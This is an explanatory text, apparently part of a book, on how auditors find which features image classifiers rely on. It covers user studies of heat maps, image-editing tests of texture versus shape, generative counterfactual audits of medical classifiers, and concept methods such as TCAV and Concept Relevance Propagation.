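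Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. With heat maps, they correctly forecast 49.2 percent of the false reports and 43.8 percent of the misses, slightly worse than chance. Heat maps of missed animals usually highlight very little, so they give few clues about what the network failed to find.

Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that can be located on or near the animal, such as ears, legs and outline, from general attributes, such as background, color, contrast and blur. Features that can be located made up 83.9 percent of the answers from participants who saw heat maps and 54.6 percent of the answers from those who didn't. For horses, participants who saw heat maps mentioned the legs, tail and belly more often, while those who didn't see them mentioned color and background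 more often.

The likely reason is that contrast and lighting, like the inverted colors of some Mount Sinai X-rays, have no specific location for a heat map to highlight. Highlighted legs may also draw a reader's attention away from attributes the map can't show. The heat maps improved people's lists if this network did rely on legs, but nobody measured which features it used, so we can't tell whether the lists got better or worse.

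### Predicting the model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They reasoned that someone who understands a model's rule can apply it to new pictures. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

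One group saw only the pictures and answers. Six other groups also saw heat maps while studying, and each group's maps came from a different method. They did not see heat maps while predicting, because a map might give the answer away. An eighth group studied with maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model, to test whether any colorful map would make people pay more attention.

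The usefulness of a method is a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy after studying with heat maps ÷ accuracy after studying without them

A score of 1 means that the heat maps made no difference. In the task with wolves and huskies, for example, people who studied with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5 percent accuracy over the three rounds, and people without heat maps averaged 61.6 percent, so Grad-CAM's score was 82.5 ÷ 61.6 = 1.34. Accuracy here means agreement with the model, so participants got credit for predicting its mistakes.

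The experiment had three scenarios. In the first, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the pictures were ones it got wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used a standard ImageNet model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the pictures were again ones the model got wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

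| What people saw while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
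| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heat maps helped most with the wolves and huskies, where Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heat maps. They helped less with the leaves, where the best methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM, the best method for the wolves, had the lowest average for the foxes, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

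Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure with the foxes. One was that the heat maps did not reflect what the model used. They tested this by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the model's output fell, but the results did not explain the failure. Across the other two scenarios, methods that did well on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Another was that the heat maps were too complicated. They estimated complexity from how well a map compresses as an image file, and the fox maps were not unusually complex by that measure.

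They favor the explanation that the heat maps showed where the model looked but not what it responded to. This matters most when the two classes look alike in the highlighted places. The researchers measured this similarity with software that approximates human judgments. It was high for the foxes with every method, and heat maps were generally less useful when it was higher.

This fits the wolf result well. A reader who learns that the background matters can see whether it is snow or grass, which is enough to predict the model's answer. But the evidence comes from only three scenarios, which also differ in other ways. The fox model's mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures, and then no display would have helped. A better test would give people information about the feature itself and check whether their predictions improve.

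### Adding examples of the feature

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method behind the woodpecker example, was tested in this way by its developers. The display they used breaks the explanation into concepts found inside the network. Each of the four most important concepts has its own heat map and example pictures showing what the network uses it for. A later section explains how the method works.

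The researchers trained two networks on ImageNet photographs. For one, they put a thick black border around the training pictures of 30 classes, which made the border a useful cue. For the other, they put it around every picture, so it carried no information. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's output by 31.2 percent on average, but the second's by only 0.3 percent. They therefore knew the right answer when they asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction.

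The experiment had 125 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk and divided into five groups, each of which saw one kind of explanation. Every participant judged 14 pictures, seven from each network, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
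| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Concept heat maps with examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the concept display was a large improvement. When the border had no effect, people using Grad-CAM still blamed it 47 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people using the concept display. Participants judged their own performance poorly, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. Participants also gave the most useful display the lowest score for clarity.

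Other parts of the display besides the example pictures may have helped the participants. Each concept had a short written label, suggested by software and edited by the researchers where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border would have made the task much easier. The separate heat maps may also have made the border easier to spot. The participants already knew which feature to look for, so the experiment tested whether they could judge the model's reliance on a named feature. It didn't test whether they could identify the border as a cue on their own, or tell whether the model relied on its color or its straight edges.

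An earlier experiment with concept displays, reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), had a very different result. The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the pictures used to train the network, the animals' color and the shape of their blocks also gave some clue to which animal it was, but the background and the animal's posture did not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to confirm that the network relied mainly on the legs, less on color and even less on shape.

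They then recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with three videos, and asked whether each attribute was relevant to the network. One group saw examples of concepts that software had found inside the network, with the corresponding regions highlighted. Another saw counterfactual images, which are pictures edited to change the network's answer. A third saw only ordinary pictures, sorted by how strongly the network classified them as one animal or the other. The table covers the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept. The overall figure also includes posture.

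| What people saw | Overall | Legs | Color | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts with highlighted regions | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. One noticed that some rows highlighted the animal and not the background, and wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". The concepts had no written labels to settle which it was, and an ordinary heat map is ambiguous in the same way. Each concept was also only weakly related to the network's output, so it would be hard to interpret even with a perfect display.

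The counterfactual images made color easier to find than the sorted pictures did, though their overall advantage was too small to rule out chance. They also changed the background very slightly, which some participants took as a sign that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues conclude that such edits should change only the relevant attributes.

### When the background keeps repeating

People may also notice a feature in every example without counting it against the model. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI system's decision about whether each scene was dangerous. Participants also saw five more photographs, supposedly of scenes the system treated as similar, and rated how well the system had done its job from 0 to 100.

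The researchers varied which features the five photographs shared with the original. If all five showed a person equally close to the tracks, this suggested that the system used distance, while varied distances suggested that it didn't. The same reasoning applied to the direction the person faced, the person's action and the background. A background that was always the same should have worried a careful reader, because it suggested that the system used something that had no bearing on danger in these photographs.

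| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave higher ratings when the relevant features stayed the same, but the background made no significant difference. Of the 59 people, 40 rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred a varied one, so the average was not the result of opposing preferences cancelling out. When the distance to the tracks varied, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

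They did this even though the instruction video had warned that examples can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the system will cope with other pictures. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a warning helped people who saw concept scores, but those scores named the suspicious feature. Here, participants had to notice the repetition themselves and work out why it was bad.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people ignored the background because they answered an easier question, which features matter for danger, instead of the harder question of what the system had used. This is plausible, but participants were never asked whether the system used the background. Some may have known that it did and still thought it had done its job well.

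In Romy Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants preferred examples that closely matched the original scene, and did not distinguish between examples that generalized sensibly and examples that got a feature wrong. For instance, they rated examples where people on the tracks were doing various things about the same as examples where everyone was doing the same wrong thing. An auditor who judged concept displays this way could prefer a model that had memorized its training scenes over one that had learned to generalize.

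Adding information about the feature therefore seems to help when the display separates that feature from others and the reader knows to check it, as with the black border. It does not reliably help people discover an unknown feature from a set of examples. If the example X-rays all contain a bright, round marker with an L, the reader still can't tell whether the model uses the letter, the brightness or the shape, just as with the original heat map.

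### From crowd workers to trained auditors

Most of these participants had a few minutes of training and no experience of auditing models. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. A trained auditor would probably avoid some of the mistakes. For example, they should know that a repeated background is a bad sign.

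The few studies of experts give little reason to expect heat maps to work much better for them than for lay users. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 11 machine-learning researchers to judge whether a network had labeled pictures correctly. The five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps were right 68.0 percent of the time, and the six who saw the three most similar training pictures were right 76.7 percent of the time. Lay users doing the same task scored 72.6 percent with heat maps and 76.1 percent with similar pictures. The expert groups were very small and saw different random selections of pictures, so the experts' lower score with heat maps means little. But the study found no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works made its maps more useful.

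Similar pictures did not always help either. On a harder set of dog breeds, which included images altered to fool the network, lay users did worse with similar pictures than with only the network's confidence score (57.2 against 61.7 percent). They often couldn't tell the breeds in those pictures apart.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Seeing an AI system's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps brought it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

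The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports on a study of patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see an AI system's predictions with or without image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

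*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps and found similar results. Heat maps made no difference more often than they helped. They sometimes led people to agree with wrong predictions, and people could not always tell from them whether a model had used the intended features. But the results varied a great deal with the task, and the doctors in these studies were diagnosing patients under time pressure, which is different from auditing a model to find which feature it used.

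Auditors have more time than crowd workers and can compare many pictures, so the crowd workers' figures probably understate what a trained person could do. But even a trained person cannot recover information that the display leaves out. An expert who had only the occlusion score for the red disc would also have to guess which feature the model used, but would know to test the disc's color and shape separately.

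## Changing the image: tests that separate features in the same place

In the red disc example, changing only the color showed whether a model used color. Changing only one feature is much harder in real photographs, and researchers who edited images in different ways have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape suggests one answer and whose texture suggests another. They made the pictures with style-transfer software, which keeps the contours of one image and fills them with the surface patterns of another. In one example, a cat's outline contains an elephant's wrinkled skin. A heat map that was bright over this animal would fit either answer, "cat" or "elephant".

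People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose the shape 22.1 percent of the time, and it labeled the cat an Indian elephant. Three other networks also chose the texture more often, in 57 to 83 percent of such answers. All four had correctly recognized the original objects and textures when shown separately, so they could use either cue when nothing contradicted it.

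The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. This network classified images by shape 81 percent of the time. The reliance on texture therefore depends heavily on the training data and is not built into the network's design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, later found three faults in the test. The software carried over colors and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spread the pattern across the background, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

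Many of the pictures were also hard to read. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when convolutional networks could give any ImageNet label, they assigned the shape's category to 4 percent of the pictures on average, the texture's to 21 percent, and neither to about three quarters. The usual shape-or-texture percentages leave out the pictures that got neither label. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures with cleaner cues, using objects that people recognize easily by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The two sets also show different objects, so the cleaner cues may not account for the whole change.

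### Removing one feature at a time

Even with perfect pictures, a conflict test would show only which feature determines the label when two features support different labels. Suppose a network gives an animal 3 points for matching skin texture and 2 for a matching outline, then chooses the animal with the most points. It labels the cat with elephant skin an elephant, by 3 points to 2. If a filter removes the fur texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points for the outline and no other animal gets any. Removing texture therefore doesn't reduce this network's accuracy, even though texture determines the label in every conflict.

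Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them to disrupt the object's overall shape, and used 36 squares to disrupt smaller shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited ones.

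| Who or what classified the pictures | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more under the 36-square shuffle than under smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on small shapes rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance.

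That conclusion assumes the edits were equally severe. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 36-square shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the figures show why a larger drop in accuracy might simply reflect a harsher edit.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the edits on a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no neural network. They then calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an edit is:

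damage = 1 − J after the edit ÷ J before the edit

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, then compared the effects at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

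This result doesn't settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues warped the pictures instead of shuffling squares, because shuffling creates false edges and mixes objects with their backgrounds. The new edit, as well as the matched damage, may therefore be part of why their result differs from Burgert and colleagues'. Blur also weakens outlines. In their own check, it reduced one of two measures of shape to 57 percent of its original value, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. Their simple measurements may also miss information that a network uses.

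*The Shape of Events* (2026), which trained networks to give more weight to shape, handles the dispute sensibly by reporting its conflict results as a shift in preference and treating edits that suppress a feature as a separate, complementary test. An auditor could go further and always report the edit together with the feature. A statement such as "Accuracy fell to 28 percent of its original level when we shuffled 36 squares" will remain true even if researchers redefine shape and texture.

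Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to medicine. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, including tissue samples, blood cells and skin, removing the color made most of the networks much less accurate. The exception was chest X-rays, which are already gray. Doctors also use color in some of these tasks, so this reliance may be appropriate, but an auditor needs to know which colors matter and where they come from.

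### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Blurring or shuffling tests a feature that the auditor has already thought of. To find features that nobody had listed in advance, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained image generators to make edits that changed a classifier's answer, then asked dermatologists to describe what had changed in the images. They reported this work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

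They audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it:

- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier, of which a later version received approval for use in Europe
- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

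The researchers used one collection of 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and another of 889 ordinary photographs. They trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and collection, ten in all. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

A generator receives an image and a target from 0 to 9, then edits the image to bring the classifier's output close to the value that target represents. Target 0 represents an output of about 0.05 (very likely benign), and target 9 about 0.95 (very likely malignant). The generator is trained to meet three requirements. A second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, has to classify the edited image as real. The classifier's output has to be close to the target value. And when the generator edits the new image back toward the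 original output, the result has to resemble the original image, which discourages excessive changes.

An earlier version of this technique compared edited images only with real images that had received the same classifier output. If most images rated malignant included a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. To remove this incentive, DeGrave and colleagues compared the edited images with all real images. They also weakened the third requirement until the edits were large enough for a person to see.

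From each original, a generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking changes the generator makes to every image for features the classifier uses. If the generator slightly softens every image, for example, both versions will be soft. The researchers discarded pairs that didn't get opposite labels, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers kept only originals that gave usable pairs for all five, which left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs.

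The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently and in shuffled order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. Each dermatologist typed descriptions of the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions into a list, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add something new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

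Finally, the researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted each attribute and in which direction. Suppose the dermatologists made 200 judgments about a classifier, and noted more hair in the benign version in 50 of them and more in the malignant version in 20. The scores would be 25 and 10 percent. Because the first score is at least twice the second, hair would count as a sign of a benign growth for that classifier. If the scores were 15 and 10 percent, neither direction would predominate.

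### What the dermatologists saw

The table gives the main results for lesion color and the surrounding skin.

| Attribute | Direction in which it pushed the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
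| More hair | Usually benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant in photographs |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |

A darker lesion was the most common difference, noted in most pairs. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign, so most of the classifiers were using a sensible feature. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, which may be why its response to pigment was reversed on dermatoscope images. The classifiers also responded to other features that doctors use, such as the number of colors in a lesion and, in three cases, an irregular network of pigment.

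DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature showing that dermatologists commonly use features of the surrounding skin in this way. Some of these features may still be informative. Brown spots can reflect a person's age or time in the sun, and hair can be a clue to where on the body a growth is. But Scanoma wrongly classified one harmless growth as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves, a reason few doctors would accept.

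Hair could also be a shortcut. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests that a classifier's training images might have included many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That would fit the photographs in which hair pushed the answer toward malignant, but not the dermatoscope images, where hair usually pushed it toward benign. Checking this would require counting the hairy images in each training set.

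Heat maps would probably have missed most of this. A lesion's darkness, number of colors and pigment network all occupy the same patch of skin, and color balance has no particular location. In *More than skin deep*, an account of the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School, the computer scientist Su-In Lee says that heat maps are enough for many purposes but don't suit features that overlap or appear as differences in texture and tone. This judgment is based on how heat maps work, as the researchers didn't ask dermatologists to audit the same classifiers with them. Heat maps might well have shown that a classifier depended on hair or brown spots, which have definite locations.

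### Checking the pink tint

The dermatologists could have described a change between paired images that did not itself affect a classifier. DeGrave and colleagues would have liked to check by editing each attribute separately, but they knew of no reliable way to make edits such as adding an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. Color was an exception. The pinkness the dermatologists noted often covered the whole image, which suggested lighting or camera settings more than inflamed skin.

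The researchers therefore shifted the color of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed amount in many directions, including toward pink. They used a color system that represents lightness separately, so they could change the tint without changing the lightness. DeepDerm gave the pinker images more benign outputs and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is strong evidence because the test changed the images with a simple formula instead of a generator.

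How often dermatologists note an attribute is a poor measure of how much a model relies on it. They noted a pinkness difference most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 percent of pairs with a given direction. But DeepDerm responded most to the direct color shift, with its output falling by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequency also depends on how easily people notice a change, how readily the generator makes it and how many images it could apply to. A subtle change can therefore have a large effect on the output and still rarely appear in the dermatologists' notes.

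### Eyeliner and collarbones

A generator like DeGrave and colleagues' can change several attributes at once, and the dermatologists then have to separate them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a Google method called StylEx to change one attribute at a time. It has four stages:

1. Train a classifier, or take an existing one, and check that it performs well.
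2. Train a generator to copy images so closely that the classifier gives each copy nearly the same output as the original.
3. Change the generator's internal settings one at a time, and keep those that most affect the classifier's output.
4. Show the edited images to a panel that includes doctors, social scientists and engineers.

The second stage matters because an ordinary generator could leave out small details that the classifier uses. In the third stage, the researchers began with 5,952 settings and dropped 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining setting up and down on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They also dropped settings with inconsistent effects. About ten remained for each classifier.

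The researchers tried StylEx on eight tasks, using photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. The table gives one result for each.

| Image | Prediction | Change that raised it | How the panel interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | Spokes growing into the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | High long-term blood sugar | Paler eyelid edge | Possible sign of a gland disease more common in diabetes |
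| Front of the eye | Low hemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably related to sex and age |
| Retina | Smoking | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Retina | Male sex | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of what earlier research suggested |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
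| Chest X-ray | Black race | Lower collarbones | Probably related to how the X-ray was taken |

The known signs serve as a control. Doctors already recognize a cataract by its spokes, so a method that missed the spokes would be hard to trust on unfamiliar features. Recovering them shows that StylEx can find a real feature, but it doesn't show how many others StylEx misses.

Low levels of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, are common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and adding eyeliner raised its prediction that the person was female. The panel therefore suspected that makeup was a proxy for sex. A heat map might have been bright over the eyelid, and an eye doctor could reasonably have interpreted that as a response to pale or inflamed tissue.

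The classifier associated lower collarbones with Black patients, which puzzled the panel at first. Collarbones usually appear higher in X-rays taken from front to back, often at a patient's bedside, and the panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because they have higher hospitalization rates in the United States. In this collection, however, front-to-back views made up 68.9 percent of the images of Black patients, compared with 75.9 percent for White patients, which could explain the result.

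But this difference is too small to explain much of the classifier's success. For all patients who weren't Black, the figure was 75.1 percent, so a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The classifier's AUC was 0.961. The collarbones may also reflect posture or something else not in the records. StylEx found a feature that affects the classifier, and the panel found a plausible reason for it, but most of the classifier's ability to predict race must come from other features.

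### Linked features and missing names

Generators often change certain features together because those features nearly always change together in the training images. In the skin-cancer audit, the versions that classifiers labeled malignant often had darker surrounding skin. This could reflect a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or a different camera setting, and DeGrave and colleagues say that their images can't distinguish these possibilities. The description "darker surrounding skin" also covered images in which only the skin next to the lesion had darkened, which makes the lesion look larger, or a shadow had deepened.

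If the classifier responds to skin tone itself, people with darker skin may get more false alarms under any lighting. If it responds to dim lighting, better instructions for taking photographs might help, but people with darker skin could still have a problem because many cameras reproduce light skin more accurately. Photographing the same people under several lamps would test the effect of lighting with skin tone held fixed.

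Newer generators may make more convincing images that still change two features at once. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, to add signs of disease to healthy retinas while preserving the blood vessels that identify the patient. Experts found the results realistic, but realism doesn't show that only one feature changed, because real diseases often change two at once.

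People also have to be able to see and name an attribute before it can appear in an audit report. Lang and colleagues found some changes that the experts could see in an animation but couldn't describe or explain. Because time was short, one expert in each field chose which attributes to show the full panel, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. That is reasonable when looking for new signs of disease but riskier when looking for shortcuts, which may make no physiological sense. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists describe anything they noticed, but acknowledge that people may still overlook patterns that only a network would use.

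Experts can also find a plausible explanation for almost any result. One StylEx attribute was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew whether the ring raised or lowered the model's prediction, they reasoned that it would be associated with higher blood sugar, since diabetes control tends to worsen over time. The ring lowered the predicted blood sugar. The panel then suggested that the screening program had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving relatively healthy older people in the data. The researchers found support for this in the records, but an auditor without access to those records could not have checked the explanation.

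In a Google post about the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) say that the method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes, so the result doesn't show that eyeliner affects hemoglobin. The edits give better evidence about the classifier, because its output changed when the researchers changed the image, but they don't show which property of the eyeliner mattered. The panel noted that the makeup in these images was black and wondered whether lighter or metallic eyeliner, or the same eyeliner on darker skin, would have the same effect. The classifier might respond to any dark line along the eyelid, including thick natural lashes. To help test this, researchers could photograph the same people on the same day without makeup, with black eyeliner and with pale eyeliner, because their hemoglobin would hardly change between photographs.

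## Looking inside the model: finding and naming the concepts it uses

Editing an image can only test a change that someone thought of or that a generator happened to make. An auditor with a copy of the network can also examine the numbers it computes while producing its answer.

Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, often several hundred, and each channel applies one small filter. A channel's activation at a given place measures how strongly its filter responds there, so one channel might be active on red spots and another on thin white lines. A layer's activations form a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Here, a concept is a named feature that someone has matched to a channel or to a direction in that space, since neither comes with a label.

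### Concepts that the auditor supplies

TCAV, which did better than heat maps at confirming a suspected tag, starts from the auditor's own examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explain how to test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
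3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly in that direction.

The last step uses a derivative:

S = (slope of the zebra score with respect to each activation) · v

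The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a layer has only two activations, with slopes of 2 and −1, and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, moving toward "striped" raises the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures. They discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and "female" for aprons.

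TCAV's developers also tested it on a case where the right answer was known. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each, and varied how often the word matched the picture. They measured how much each network relied on the words by its accuracy on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this measure. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether the picture or the word mattered more, they were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

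TCAV has two weaknesses as a measure of reliance. It counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score very slightly gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. S is also a slope, so, like the input gradient, it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

The direction also captures everything the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" direction to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first. In the invented hospital, comparing bright, round L markers with random X-rays would produce a direction that mixes letter, brightness and shape. To separate closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues compare them with each other, such as stripes with dots and meshes. An auditor could likewise compare bright, round L markers with bright, round R markers, so that only the letter differs.

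The examples may also be wrong. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, inspected a published collection of example images for 170 concepts. They dropped 27 concepts, including "clock", "faucet" and "eyebrow", because many of the images were mislabeled.

### Following one channel at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation needs no examples from the auditor. Achtibat and colleagues built it on layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, their method keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of the others to zero, and then continues back to the pixels as usual. For each unit j and each of its inputs i, the rule is:

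relevance passed from j to i = (i's contribution to j ÷ j's total input) × relevance of j, if j is in the chosen channel, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model gives a woodpecker a score of 10. At one layer, 6 of this passes through a channel that responds to red and 4 through a channel that responds to round shapes, and both channels draw on the same patch around the eye. An ordinary map puts 10 on that patch. The new method makes a separate map for each channel, one with 6 on the patch and the other with 4, and the two add up to the ordinary map.

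This separates the channels' contributions but doesn't show what each channel responds to. To find that out, researchers usually look at the images that activate a channel most. But a channel can be very active on an image without contributing to the answer, so Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which it contributes the most relevance.

This helped with the photograph of the northern flicker, where the ordinary map did not show whether color or shape mattered. The example images for one of the most relevant channels were all red, and those for another showed only black or brown eyes. The researchers named these channels "red spot" and "black eyes" and concluded that color was a very relevant cue. Two more channels responded to dots on the bird's body. This dotted texture contributed more to the prediction than anything on the head, even though the head was the brightest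 part of the ordinary map.

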